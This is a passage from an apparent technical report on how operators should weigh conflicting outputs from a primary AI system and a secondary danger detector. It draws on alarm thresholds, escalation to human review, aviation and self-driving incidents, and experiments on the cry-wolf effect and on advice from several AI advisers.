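An organisation can decide in advance which system prevails, rather than weighing each conflict as it arises. The Überlingen collision of 2002 shows what can happen without a clear rule. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), the Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from the controller and their collision-avoidance system almost simultaneously. The controller repeated his order 14 seconds after first giving it, and the aircraft collided about half a minute later. According to Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, US regulations already directed pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system in such a conflict, but those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not address the question.

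This problem had already arisen in January 2001, when a trainee controller in Japan gave one of two airliners on converging paths an instruction that conflicted with its collision-avoidance system's advice. The pilots saw each other in time, and the aircraft, with 677 people on board, passed about 35 feet apart, according to Albright.

Fixed precedence suits this conflict because the crew has only seconds to act and no time to investigate which instruction is right. The system also coordinates its instructions, sending one aircraft up and the other down. If one crew obeys the controller instead, the other crew's correct manoeuvre can become dangerous, as happened at Überlingen, where both aircraft descended. A pilot's judgement about which source is more reliable therefore helps only if the other pilot reaches the matching conclusion. FlightGlobal reports that German investigators called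 clear and unambiguous instructions for crews an essential condition for the system to work.

Even this rule has exceptions. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, says the advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, FlightGlobal reports. Crews also don't always follow the rule. In 2011 two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. A forum post by Squawk7777 (2013) reproduces an Aviation Herald summary of the Swiss investigation, which found that one crew first followed the collision-avoidance system but then obeyed air traffic control.

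Independent safety monitors that can override a self-driving car's planner have the same kind of precedence. There may also be too little time for anyone to weigh the two systems' outputs. But the planner and the monitor control a single vehicle, with no second crew whose manoeuvre has to match, so the case for precedence rests mainly on how often the monitor is right and how safe its fallback is.

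A weak warning deserves precedence less than a collision-avoidance advisory does. Even TCAS II starts with a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft, and instructs them to climb or descend only if the threat persists.

The table shows how much the choice of rule affects the total cost in the running example, over the 9,732 cases in which the primary recommends proceeding.

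| Rule | Errors independent | Errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the recommendation | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Stop at every warning | 1,300 | 1,741 |
| Check after every warning | 1,030 | 1,426 |
| Check every case | 1,635 | 1,635 |

Stopping at every warning costs less than ignoring the warnings if the systems err independently, but more if their errors overlap. Checking after every warning is the cheapest of the four rules in both cases. Most of its cost comes from the accidents that no warning precedes, which number 18 or 27 depending on whether the errors overlap.

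Weighing and fixed precedence are therefore compatible. A designer can estimate the probabilities and costs from past cases, work out the best action for each combination of signals, and give operators the result as a simple rule. In the running example, the operator would proceed when the primary recommends it and the secondary gives no warning, check when the primary recommends proceeding but the secondary warns against it, and stop when the primary does not recommend proceeding. Case-by-case judgement can improve on this rule when the operator knows something the designer left out, such as the presence of a mountain, and has time to use it.

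### Escalation to human review

Many organisations use human reviewers as the check. A simple way to choose which cases they review is to set thresholds for the AI system's confidence. The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* gives an example in which predictions with more than 95% confidence proceed automatically, those between 70% and 95% may get extra validation or human review, and those below 70% get extensive oversight or lead to a cautious fallback. In its self-driving car example, lane changes need more than 98% confidence to proceed automatically, and those between 85% and 98% trigger further sensor checks.

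These percentages are illustrations, and they would lead to different decisions in the running example. At a 3.0% risk, or 97% confidence in safety, the operation would proceed without a check under the general limits but would be checked under the lane-change limits. At a 0.8% risk it would proceed without a check under both, although a check is the better choice given the costs in the example. An operator therefore has to derive the limits from the costs and apply them to the combined probability, because the primary's own confidence doesn't account for the warning. The institute also cautions that fixed limits can become unsuitable as conditions change.

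More recent methods adjust the limits as reviewers respond. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes CARE, a method for yes-or-no decisions such as whether a driving situation will lead to a collision. CARE compares the AI's past answers with those of human reviewers and uses the differences to correct the AI's answers and confidence in similar new cases. If the AI has misjudged pedestrians at one intersection, for example, CARE also adjusts its judgements at similar ones. CARE accepts a corrected answer only if the corrected confidence exceeds a limit, calculated from past cases to keep the overall error rate below a level the user chooses. CARE raises the limit where versions of the corrected model fitted to different parts of the past data disagree. It also sends reviewers some cases that are likely to improve its corrections, even when confidence is high.

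The researchers tested CARE on driving collisions, hate speech, unsafe use of tools by robots, and hazards in workplace videos. On the workplace videos, with a permitted error rate of 5%, CARE sent 21.7% of cases to a human. A method that calibrates the AI's confidence but does not correct its answers sent 57.1%. The share that this simpler method escalated also depended heavily on how it measured confidence. With a 2.5% error limit, the share was 28 percentage points higher when the method used the AI's stated confidence, which was too high, than when it inferred confidence from the AI's predicted probability. CARE escalated a similar share with either measure because it corrects the confidence as well as the answer.

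CARE's guarantee covers the average error rate over all cases, but not the rate for conflicts between a confident recommendation and a weak warning, which may be rare. In the driving test, the average error rate stayed below 5% in each of six types of situation, including those where the AI had originally done worst, but the guarantee does not ensure this. The guarantee also depends on new cases coming from the same source as old ones and on the human always being right. In the experiments, the "human" was the reference answer in each dataset, so the results show how many cases need review but not how well real reviewers would handle them.

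The bigger problem for rare dangers is that the guarantee treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equal errors. In the running example, a system that always recommended proceeding would be wrong in only 1% of cases. It would satisfy a 5% limit without referring any case to a human, but it would prevent no accidents. An operator using such a method would need a separate limit on missed dangers, or a measure of error that accounts for the harm each error causes.

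Human review also has to come early enough. In the 2026 episode involving a Chinese ship, it came only shortly before the planned boarding. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that the false report about the ship's cargo circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst gave the chatbot information from the ship's cargo manifest and then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, a format that military decision-makers usually treat as reliable.

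The account rests on four unnamed sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the error came to light. No second AI system is known to have objected, so the case cannot show how to weigh a warning. It does show why the timing of a check matters. Officials could still recall the aircraft, but they could not have undone a boarding, and a review before takeoff would have left more time to find the mistake. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials familiar with the government's AI systems said the government has no single standard for checking AI-produced information.

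## Which weak warnings should be reported at all

Operators never see many weak warnings, so they can't act on them. A danger detector usually computes a score for every case, but it shows the operator a warning only if the score reaches a reporting threshold that its designers chose. If the score is lower, the operator sees nothing, just as if the detector had found no sign of danger.

Suppose the secondary system in the running example works this way, and its threshold produces the 40% hit rate and 4% false-alarm rate. Suppose also that its scores follow one bell curve in safe cases and another of the same width, centred higher, in dangerous cases. The hit and false-alarm rates then determine how far apart the curves are, and a score at the threshold is about 4.5 times as common in dangerous cases as in safe ones. If the two systems err independently, a score just below the threshold raises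 the risk after a confident recommendation from 0.3% to 1.4%. At the costs used in the last section, a check is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.34%, but the operator doesn't know to check because the system doesn't report scores below the threshold.

### Misses and false alarms

Lowering the threshold reveals more dangers but also lets through more false alarms. The table shows six settings for the secondary across 10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous.

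| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.5% | 14 | 50 | 22% |
| 20% | 1% | 20 | 99 | 17% |
| 40% (running example) | 4% | 40 | 396 | 9% |
| 59% | 10% | 59 | 990 | 6% |
| 74% | 20% | 74 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 93% | 50% | 93 | 4,950 | 2% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. A useless detector produces a straight diagonal line, because it flags the same share of dangerous and safe cases at every threshold. A better detector's curve bends further towards the corner where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero. The area under the curve (AUROC), the measure of discrimination used earlier, is 0.86 here.

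As a system reports weaker warnings, each additional danger it catches brings more false alarms than the one before. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 4% adds about 15 false warnings for every extra true one, and raising it from 10% to 20% adds about 62. Changing the threshold only trades missed dangers against false alarms. Reducing both requires better evidence, for example from another sensor.

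### Why most warnings of rare dangers are false

In the running example, the secondary gives 40 true warnings and 396 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 9%. Safe cases outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on safe cases can produce more false warnings than there are dangerous cases.

Raising the hit rate wouldn't improve the positive predictive value much. If the secondary caught every danger but kept its 4% false-alarm rate, it would give 100 true warnings and 396 false ones, so only 20% of its warnings would be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.4% and leaving the hit rate at 40% would raise that share to 50%. The rarer the danger, the lower the share, as the command checker example showed.

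A low positive predictive value is not in itself a reason to suppress warnings. A 9% chance of danger is more than four times the 2% action threshold. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, point out that even perfect probability forecasts produce "false" alarms. If a forecaster correctly puts the chance of a storm at 10%, nine such warnings in ten will come before calm weather. (They use "false alarm rate" for the share of warnings that prove false, which in the running example is 91% rather than 4%.)

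### How the response changes the best threshold

The right setting depends on what the operator does after a warning. The next table gives the total loss over the 9,732 cases where the primary recommends proceeding, assuming the two systems err independently. Ignoring all warnings would lose 1,500 units.

| False-alarm rate | Stop at every warning | Check after every warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,342 | 1,322 |
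| 1% | 1,298 | 1,246 |
| 4% | 1,300 | 1,030 |
| 10% | 1,610 | 873 |
| 20% | 2,347 | 809 |
| 50% | 4,980 | 996 |

The best threshold produces false alarms in about 2% of safe cases if every warning stops the operation, and in about 21% if every warning leads to a quick check. A designer who doesn't know what a detector's warnings will trigger can therefore set the threshold far from the best one, even with accurate figures for the detector itself.

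### When people stop responding

These totals assume that the operator responds to every warning. Roulston and Smith, writing about weather forecasts, worked out what happens if people respond less as more of the warnings prove false. They begin with Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, pricing the villagers' run to the hillside at $60 and the sheep lost in an attack at $600. At those prices, the boy should have cried wolf whenever the chance of a wolf was above 10%, so as many as nine cries in ten could have been false. But the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

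In the model, a forecaster issues a warning whenever the probability of danger exceeds a threshold *t*, and people respond to a share *q* of warnings. If responding costs *C* and an unprotected loss costs *L*, the expected cost after a warning at probability *p* is:

*q* × *C* + (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L*

If *q* stays the same at every threshold, the best threshold is *C*/*L*, just as it would be if everyone responded. Roulston and Smith then try the simplest alternative, in which *q* equals *t*. People respond to 10% of warnings if the forecaster warns at 10%, and to all of them if the forecaster warns only when certain. When responding is very cheap and all forecast probabilities are equally common, the average loss is proportional to

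1 − *t* × (1 − *t*²)

Here *t* is the share of warnings people act on, and 1 − *t*² is the share of all losses that follow a warning. The loss is smallest when *t* is 1/√3, or about 58%.

If responding costs a hundredth of the loss, *L*, a forecaster who warns whenever the probability reaches 1% leaves an average loss of 0.495 × *L*, because hardly anyone responds. Raising the threshold to 58% reduces the average loss to 0.31 × *L*. If everyone responded, a 1% threshold would reduce it to 0.01 × *L*. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for early warnings of severe weather. The public's intolerance of false alarms might justify that threshold, which looks too high if only the costs matter.

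The assumption that all forecast probabilities are equally common fits rare dangers poorly, so Roulston and Smith also examine a version in which high probabilities can be scarce and people's tolerance for false alarms can vary. As before, responding costs a hundredth of the loss. In the most favourable case, where high-probability forecasts are frequent and false alarms only slightly put people off, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% more than halves the average cost. If high probabilities are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, the saving is less than 5%, because people respond only to near-certain forecasts and these hardly ever occur. A higher threshold therefore does little to help an operator who has lost patience with warnings of a rare danger.

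In the running example, intolerance of false alarms can still change which of two settings is better. If the operator checks after every warning, lowering the threshold so that the false-alarm rate rises from 4% to 20% reduces the loss from 1,030 to 809 units. But if the operator checks after every warning at the 4% setting and skips some at random at the 20% setting, the 20% setting is worse once the operator checks after fewer than about 68% of its warnings.

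Roulston and Smith assumed the link between false alarms and compliance rather than measuring it, and they call it poorly understood. People may copy their neighbours or react mainly to recent false alarms. The next section covers experiments on ignored alarms. Roulston and Smith recommend publishing the probability itself, so that forecasters don't have to guess their users' costs or tolerance for false alarms.

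### The missing alert at LaGuardia

On March 22, 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 other people went to hospital. According to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*, a summary of the preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a controller cleared the truck to cross when the aircraft was about 130 feet above the ground. Eight seconds later he told the truck to stop, but it kept going.

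LaGuardia's surface-tracking system, ASDE-X, predicts the paths of aircraft and vehicles and alerts controllers to conflicts. It gave no alert before the collision. Two days later, AVweb reported an explanation from the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, who said that vehicles close together near the runway had been "merging and unmerging" in the system, which led to "the inability to create a track of high confidence".

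The preliminary report emphasizes that none of the seven emergency vehicles had a transponder, a device that transmits a vehicle's identity and position. The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says* quotes the report as saying that the system could not "uniquely identify" each vehicle or match the truck's track with the aircraft's, so it predicted no conflict. AviationPros' *Port Authority Fire Truck in Fatal LaGuardia Airport Crash* reports that a replay of the system's data showed no vehicle crossing the runway.

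A lower reporting threshold for collision alerts therefore probably would not have helped. The system seems to have lost the evidence before it could compute a collision risk. Transponders would improve the evidence, and Fortune (2026) reports that the airport's operator now plans to fit them to its rescue vehicles.

The runway also had red entrance lights, which signal when it is unsafe to enter. They stayed red until about three seconds before the collision. *NTSB Cites LaGuardia's Runway Safety System in Collision That Killed 2 Pilots* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the lights are designed to go out two to three seconds before an aircraft reaches the intersection, so this timing does not indicate a fault. The design presumably shortens the wait for stopped vehicles, but a vehicle already moving can reach the runway just as the lights go out.

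None of these accounts describes ASDE-X as machine learning. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the collision, and investigators needed to do more work to find out whether an alert could have prevented it, Homendy said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In an earlier incident, at New York's Kennedy Airport in April 2024, one controller cleared a Swiss airliner for takeoff while another was clearing four aircraft to cross the same runway. The Swiss crew saw the traffic and abandoned the takeoff. The airport's ASDE-X system issued no alert because the airliner never exceeded both of the thresholds the system uses to identify a departing aircraft, an acceleration of 1.3 metres per second squared and a speed of about 24 metres per second (88 km/h), according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

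The system had worked at Kennedy in January 2023, when an airliner crossed in front of another taking off. The NTSB found that the controller cancelled the takeoff five seconds after the alert, and that the departing aircraft slowed from a top speed of 121 mph. Lower limits would probably produce earlier alerts, but also more false ones from aircraft only moving into position.

### Uber's one-second delay in Tempe

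The software in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 recognised the danger too late, and then delayed its response by one second. Uber used this delay, which the NTSB's final report calls "action suppression", to guard against false alarms. It began whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or more abruptly than a set limit. During that second, the software verified the hazard and looked for another path, and the human safety driver could take over.

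According to the NTSB, the driver received no alert when the delay began. This contradicts the IEEE Spectrum account, in which the car alerted her during the delay. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the alert came at 0.2 seconds. The driver took the wheel almost at the moment of the collision.

Uber had tied the alert sound to hard braking. The sound should have had a lower threshold, because needless hard braking can cause a crash and a needless sound is only a nuisance. An immediate alert might not have saved Herzberg, since it would have left the driver just over a second to react. The NTSB also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, according to METRO Magazine.

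The software had lost more useful evidence before the delay began. The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. After each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path from her movement across the road. The broken tracks at LaGuardia may have caused a similar loss of evidence.

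Discarding earlier readings loses evidence, because weak signals can add up. Suppose the chance of danger is 0.3%, and a sensor produces a reading that is twice as common in dangerous cases as in safe ones. One such reading raises the chance to only 0.6%, but five in a row raise it to 9% if their errors are independent. Successive readings from one sensor usually share some errors, so the real increase would be smaller. Software that starts again after each reading would stay at 0.6%. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the classification changes.

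### The false alarm in Boston

A false warning can contribute to danger too. On June 20, 2026, two airliners came within about 670 feet of each other at Boston's Logan Airport. According to preliminary NTSB findings reproduced on NTSB Reports (2026), an independent site, an American Airlines Boeing 737 had just begun its takeoff when the crew received a warning that the aircraft was not correctly set up for takeoff. The first officer cut the power, and the captain checked the flaps and other settings. They concluded that the warning was probably wrong, and the aircraft began to move again 23 seconds after it stopped.

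By then a Delta Airbus was about to land on a runway that crossed theirs. The controller thought he had seen the 737 start its takeoff and had turned his attention to a small plane still leaving the Delta flight's runway. The Delta captain saw the 737 moving and told his first officer to abandon the landing. ASDE-X gave an alert this time, but two people in the tower recalled hearing it only after the Delta crew had begun to climb away. Neither crew received a collision warning in the cockpit, according to CNN's *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm*.

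The American crew's response was reasonable by the standards of the last section, because they stopped while stopping was easy and then checked. But the controller's plan depended on their leaving at once, and he heard nothing from them about the pause. The loss from a false alarm can therefore include harm to people relying on the original timing. In the running example, suppose one pause in 1,000 led to an accident as bad as the one the operator is trying to prevent. The average loss from each check would then rise by 0.05 units, and the risk at which checking becomes worthwhile would rise from 0.34% to 0.45%.

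The incident suggests that an operator who pauses to check a warning should tell anyone whose plans assume there will be no pause. It is not a reason to suppress takeoff warnings, since an aircraft with the wrong flap setting may fail to climb. The false warning was also only one part of the sequence. When the controller noticed the conflict, he believed he had never cleared the 737 for takeoff. The investigation is still open, and nothing published so far indicates that the warning was low-confidence.

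### Sending weak signals to a program or a log

A signal too weak to interrupt a person can still go to a program. Repeated false alarms don't make a program less reliable, and it can use the score itself instead of a yes-or-no warning. Suppose the secondary in the running example keeps its current threshold for the operator but sends weaker signals, down to the 20% false-alarm setting, to an automatic check. Over 10,000 cases, the check would receive about 34 dangerous cases and 1,584 safe ones. Suppose it flags half of the dangerous cases and 5% of the safe ones for the operator.

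| Arrangement | True warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 40 | 396 |
| Current threshold plus automatic check | 57 | 475 |
| Lower threshold, no automatic check | 59 | 990 |

The automatic check finds almost as many extra dangers as the lower threshold, with about half as many false warnings in total. As with any check, the benefit depends on whether it uses different evidence and finishes in time.

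A program can also take a small precaution without asking anyone. If a weak signal suggests that a software agent is about to delete the wrong files, the program could make a backup first. The threshold for this can be very low, because a needless backup does little harm.

Logging suppressed warnings does nothing for the current case, but it can improve later decisions. If designers record only the reported warnings, they can count how many were true but can't tell how many dangers a lower threshold would catch. The log of outputs and outcomes described earlier therefore needs to include the suppressed scores. If finding out what happened is expensive, designers can investigate a random sample. In the running example, investigating one in ten of the weaker signals would mean about 160 cases for every 10,000 decisions. About three of those would be dangerous, so reliable estimates would take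 many thousands of decisions.

The records also have to last long enough for someone to use them. The cockpit voice recorders on both aircraft in the Boston incident kept at least the most recent two hours of sound. By the time investigators asked the airlines to preserve the recordings, newer sound had replaced the audio from the incident, including whatever the American crew had said while deciding that the warning was false.

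## How people respond to weak and conflicting warnings

An operator who receives a warning often has their own evidence too, such as a strange noise or a camera image. In Robinson and Sorkin's model, the operator should combine the two by requiring less evidence of danger when the alarm sounds than when it is silent. An operator who requires the same amount either way gets no benefit from the alarm.

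In the running example, stopping is better than proceeding once the probability of danger exceeds 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. For cases where the primary has recommended proceeding, the table shows how many times more common the operator's own evidence must be in dangerous cases than in safe ones before stopping becomes the better choice.

| | Errors independent | Errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary warns | 0.66 | 2.6 |
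| Secondary gives no warning | 10.6 | 7.0 |

If the systems err independently, the odds of danger after a warning are about 1 to 32, and the operator should stop unless their own evidence favours safety by a factor of more than about 1.5. Without a warning, the odds are about 1 to 517, and only strong evidence of danger justifies stopping. When the systems' errors overlap, a warning and its absence are both less informative, so the criteria for stopping with and without a warning move closer together. These figures assume that the operator's errors are independent of the systems' errors.

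### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is responding to an alarm, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when there is no alarm. Either can result from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. An operator with this bias may act on a false alarm that a quick check would have caught, or miss a danger because no alarm has sounded.

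An operator who used the secondary system in the running example would learn to distrust its warnings but feel safe when it gave none. About nine in ten of its warnings are false, and when it gives no warning, there is no danger 99.4% of the time, almost entirely because danger is rare. The operator would need a long record to notice that the system misses more dangers than it catches.

### The cry-wolf effect

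When alarms are often false, people respond to them more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, summarise two experiments that measured it. Getty and colleagues (1995) found that people mostly responded at once when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were. Bliss and colleagues (1995) tested alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants responded to a share of the alarms that roughly matched the share of true ones, which is called probability matching. Only about one in ten responded to all the alarms when most were true, or to none when most were false.

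Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 30% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An operator who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time, while one who responds to a random 30% of them is right only 58% of the time. Matching does more harm when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. In the running example, the risk after a recommendation and a warning is 3.0% if errors are independent. An operator who matched that figure would check about 12 of the 400 cases at random and would probably miss at least 11 of the 12 dangerous ones.

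Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an alarm system checked each finished container, showing a green light if it judged the container good and a red light if it judged it faulty. The system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers between groups, from 5% to 81%, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Participants practised with feedback and then learned the system's exact record. They earned two points for each right decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one, whether they missed a faulty container or repaired a good one.

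In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. The best policy was to respond to every alarm if more than half were true and to none if fewer than half were. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of the 21 students responded to nearly all of them. When at most half were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all.

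The 16 participants who ignored the alarms had good reason to under the experiment's rules. When fewer than half of the alarms were true, ignoring them all produced the most correct decisions and left more time for arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect is partly a sensible response to low stakes, but the same habit is dangerous in work where missing a real problem is far worse than making a needless repair.

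Participants were less willing to stop relying on green lights than on alarms. When at least 86% of green lights were right, everyone relied on them, however many false alarms the system produced. In the group where 90% of alarms were true, only 41% of green lights were right, so the best policy was to treat a green light as a warning too. Only 2 of the 10 participants in that group did so nearly every time.

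The results support the view that false alarms mainly weaken compliance and misses mainly weaken reliance, but Manzey and colleagues note that false alarms weakened both in some other experiments. If false alarms do weaken both, a secondary that gives many weak warnings could also lead operators to monitor more when it is silent. This extra monitoring would take time but might catch some of the dangers the secondary misses.

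### Access to the evidence behind an alarm

Being able to check an alarm nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. In the second experiment, 80 students could open a container's data, which always showed whether the alarm was right. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do any arithmetic. It was still the most common response to an alarm in every group except the one where 90% of alarms were true.

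Participants made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. When only 10% of alarms were true, participants decided correctly after 98% of them. When 70% were true, they decided correctly after 82%, because they more often acted without checking.

People also treated equal risks differently. When 90% of alarms were true, many participants accepted a 10% chance of a needless repair and responded directly. When 10% were true, they rarely accepted a 10% chance of missing a faulty container, although the penalty was the same. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made misses feel worse. They also suggest that people more easily forgive themselves for an error made by following a system than for one made by ignoring it. That tendency would help safety when the system warns of danger, but it could do harm when the system recommends proceeding with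 the operation.

Checking took time from the other task. In the three groups where at most half of the alarms were true, participants completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. At 1.5 points an order, they lost about 21 points. Where 10% of alarms were true, each run of 100 containers had about four true alarms, so checking every alarm could earn about 16 points more than ignoring them all. Checking therefore probably lowered scores slightly in that group, but it raised them considerably in the groups where 30% or 50% of alarms were true. This comparison is rough because different people took part in each experiment. If a miss had been 50 times as bad as a needless repair, checking would have been worthwhile in all three groups.

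In the third experiment, with 60 students, each check took about 14 seconds, almost twice as long as before. Participants checked slightly less, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of alarms. Adding another task had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, also with 60 students, participants also had to replace coolant in the plant. When 10% of alarms were true, participants now ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Checking was still the most common response when 30% were true.

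The extra task also made people rely more on the absence of a warning. In the group where 93% of green lights were right, participants checked about 40% of the green lights in the second experiment and about 9% in the fourth.

About 9% of the secondary's warnings in the running example are true, which is close to the lowest figure in these experiments. Operators would probably check such warnings if they had time, but might ignore most of them when busy. Giving operators fewer simultaneous tasks may therefore improve their response to weak warnings more than making each check faster.

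### Graded warnings

Operators who have no time to check can still respond selectively if the system distinguishes strong warnings from weak ones. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) describe graded alarms as another way to show operators whether an alarm is likely to be true. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) compared systems with two, three and four levels, including the green light. The 44 participants, all master's students, worked in the simulated chemical plant and could not check the alerts. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty, and each system gave 68 alerts.

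| System | Colour of alert | Alerts | Share true | Average number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels and the most with two. Since they had only the colour to go on, the response counts imply roughly the following mistakes.

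| System | Needless repairs | True alerts ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 22 | 13 |
| Three levels | 10 | 12 |
| Four levels | 9 | 9 |

The researchers found that both graded systems significantly reduced needless repairs compared with the two-level system, but that the number of misses did not differ significantly between the three systems. With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest reduction in misses.

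Grading the alerts moved the cry-wolf effect to the weakest level. Participants with the four-level system responded to only 1 of the 34 yellow alerts, although about 6 were true. Ignoring yellow alerts was a good choice when missing a true alert and responding to a false one carried the same penalty. But an operator who has learned to ignore weak alerts will still ignore them when an accident is 50 times as bad as a stop, and would dismiss a warning like the low-confidence one in the running example.

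Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that participants using the four-level system had treated red and amber as "repair" and yellow and green as "leave alone". If so, a two-level alarm with a stricter threshold should work just as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this with 60 students, comparing the same three systems with a strict two-level alarm that sounded only where the four-level system would have shown amber or red. About 69% of the strict system's alarms were true.

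Participants separated faulty containers from good ones better with the four-level system or the strict alarm than with the lenient two-level alarm. The three-level system brought no significant improvement over the lenient alarm. Participants also missed the fewest faulty containers with the strict alarm, even though it was silent for about 7 of every 30, compared with about 1 for the lenient alarm. They evidently ignored so many of the lenient alarm's warnings that they lost the benefit of its higher detection rate.

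The result supports Roulston and Smith's argument that a higher threshold for warnings can reduce losses when people tire of false alarms. But 30% of the containers were faulty, so the designers could make 69% of alarms true and still catch most faults. With danger as rare as in the running example, an alarm with a high threshold would miss most dangers, and most of its alarms would still be false.

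Adding more warning levels stops helping at some point. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared three, four and five levels in an experiment with 48 participants. Participants made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but the difference between four and five was not significant.

### Panels of AI advisers

Sometimes the only warning is that AI systems disagree. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied how 348 people responded to such disagreements. Participants read short profiles and predicted one of three things: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet their partner again. They answered, saw the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was a decision tree,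 a simple program, and was right in exactly 70% of the test cases. Participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time.

Having three advisers instead of one improved accuracy on two of the tasks. On the income task, for example, 73.7% of final answers were right with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

The panel of three advisers was either unanimous or split two to one. The next table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority's. It shows how often participants switched when the majority was right, and how often they kept their answer when the majority was wrong.

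| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous | Switched to a right majority: one dissent | Resisted a wrong majority: unanimous | Resisted a wrong majority: one dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser made people much more likely to resist the majority, whether it was right or wrong. Among these cases, final answers were right 53% to 57% of the time after unanimous advice and 47% to 51% after a split, so the dissent did not make people more accurate.

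Some of this change was reasonable, because people should follow a unanimous panel more often than a split one. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority only 70% of the time. The advisers in this experiment came from the same set of trained decision trees, so their agreement was probably weaker evidence than these figures imply.

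Advice was less helpful when five advisers split three to two. It did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, and participants' confidence fell on two of them. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. If advisers' errors are independent, a three-to-two majority is as reliable as a two-to-one majority, because opposing votes of equal weight cancel out. Yet participants improved after two-to-one splits, which suggests that the larger number of conflicting opinions was itself a problem. The evidence is indirect, because different people saw the three-adviser and five-adviser panels and the advisers' errors were not independent.

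Participants felt little pressure to conform. Their average ratings of how pushy the AI seemed ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or how much people relied on them. An operator's impression of having decided freely is therefore weak evidence that agreement between systems did not sway them.

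### Visible conflict between two assessments

When a primary and a secondary system disagree, the operator has no majority to follow or resist. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer comparison, an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 assessed each car from photographs alone, from technical details alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined assessment was right 75% of the time, whether the separate assessments agreed or disagreed.

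| | Combined advice only | Separate assessments also visible |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree: followed right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agree: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagree: followed right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments disagree: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

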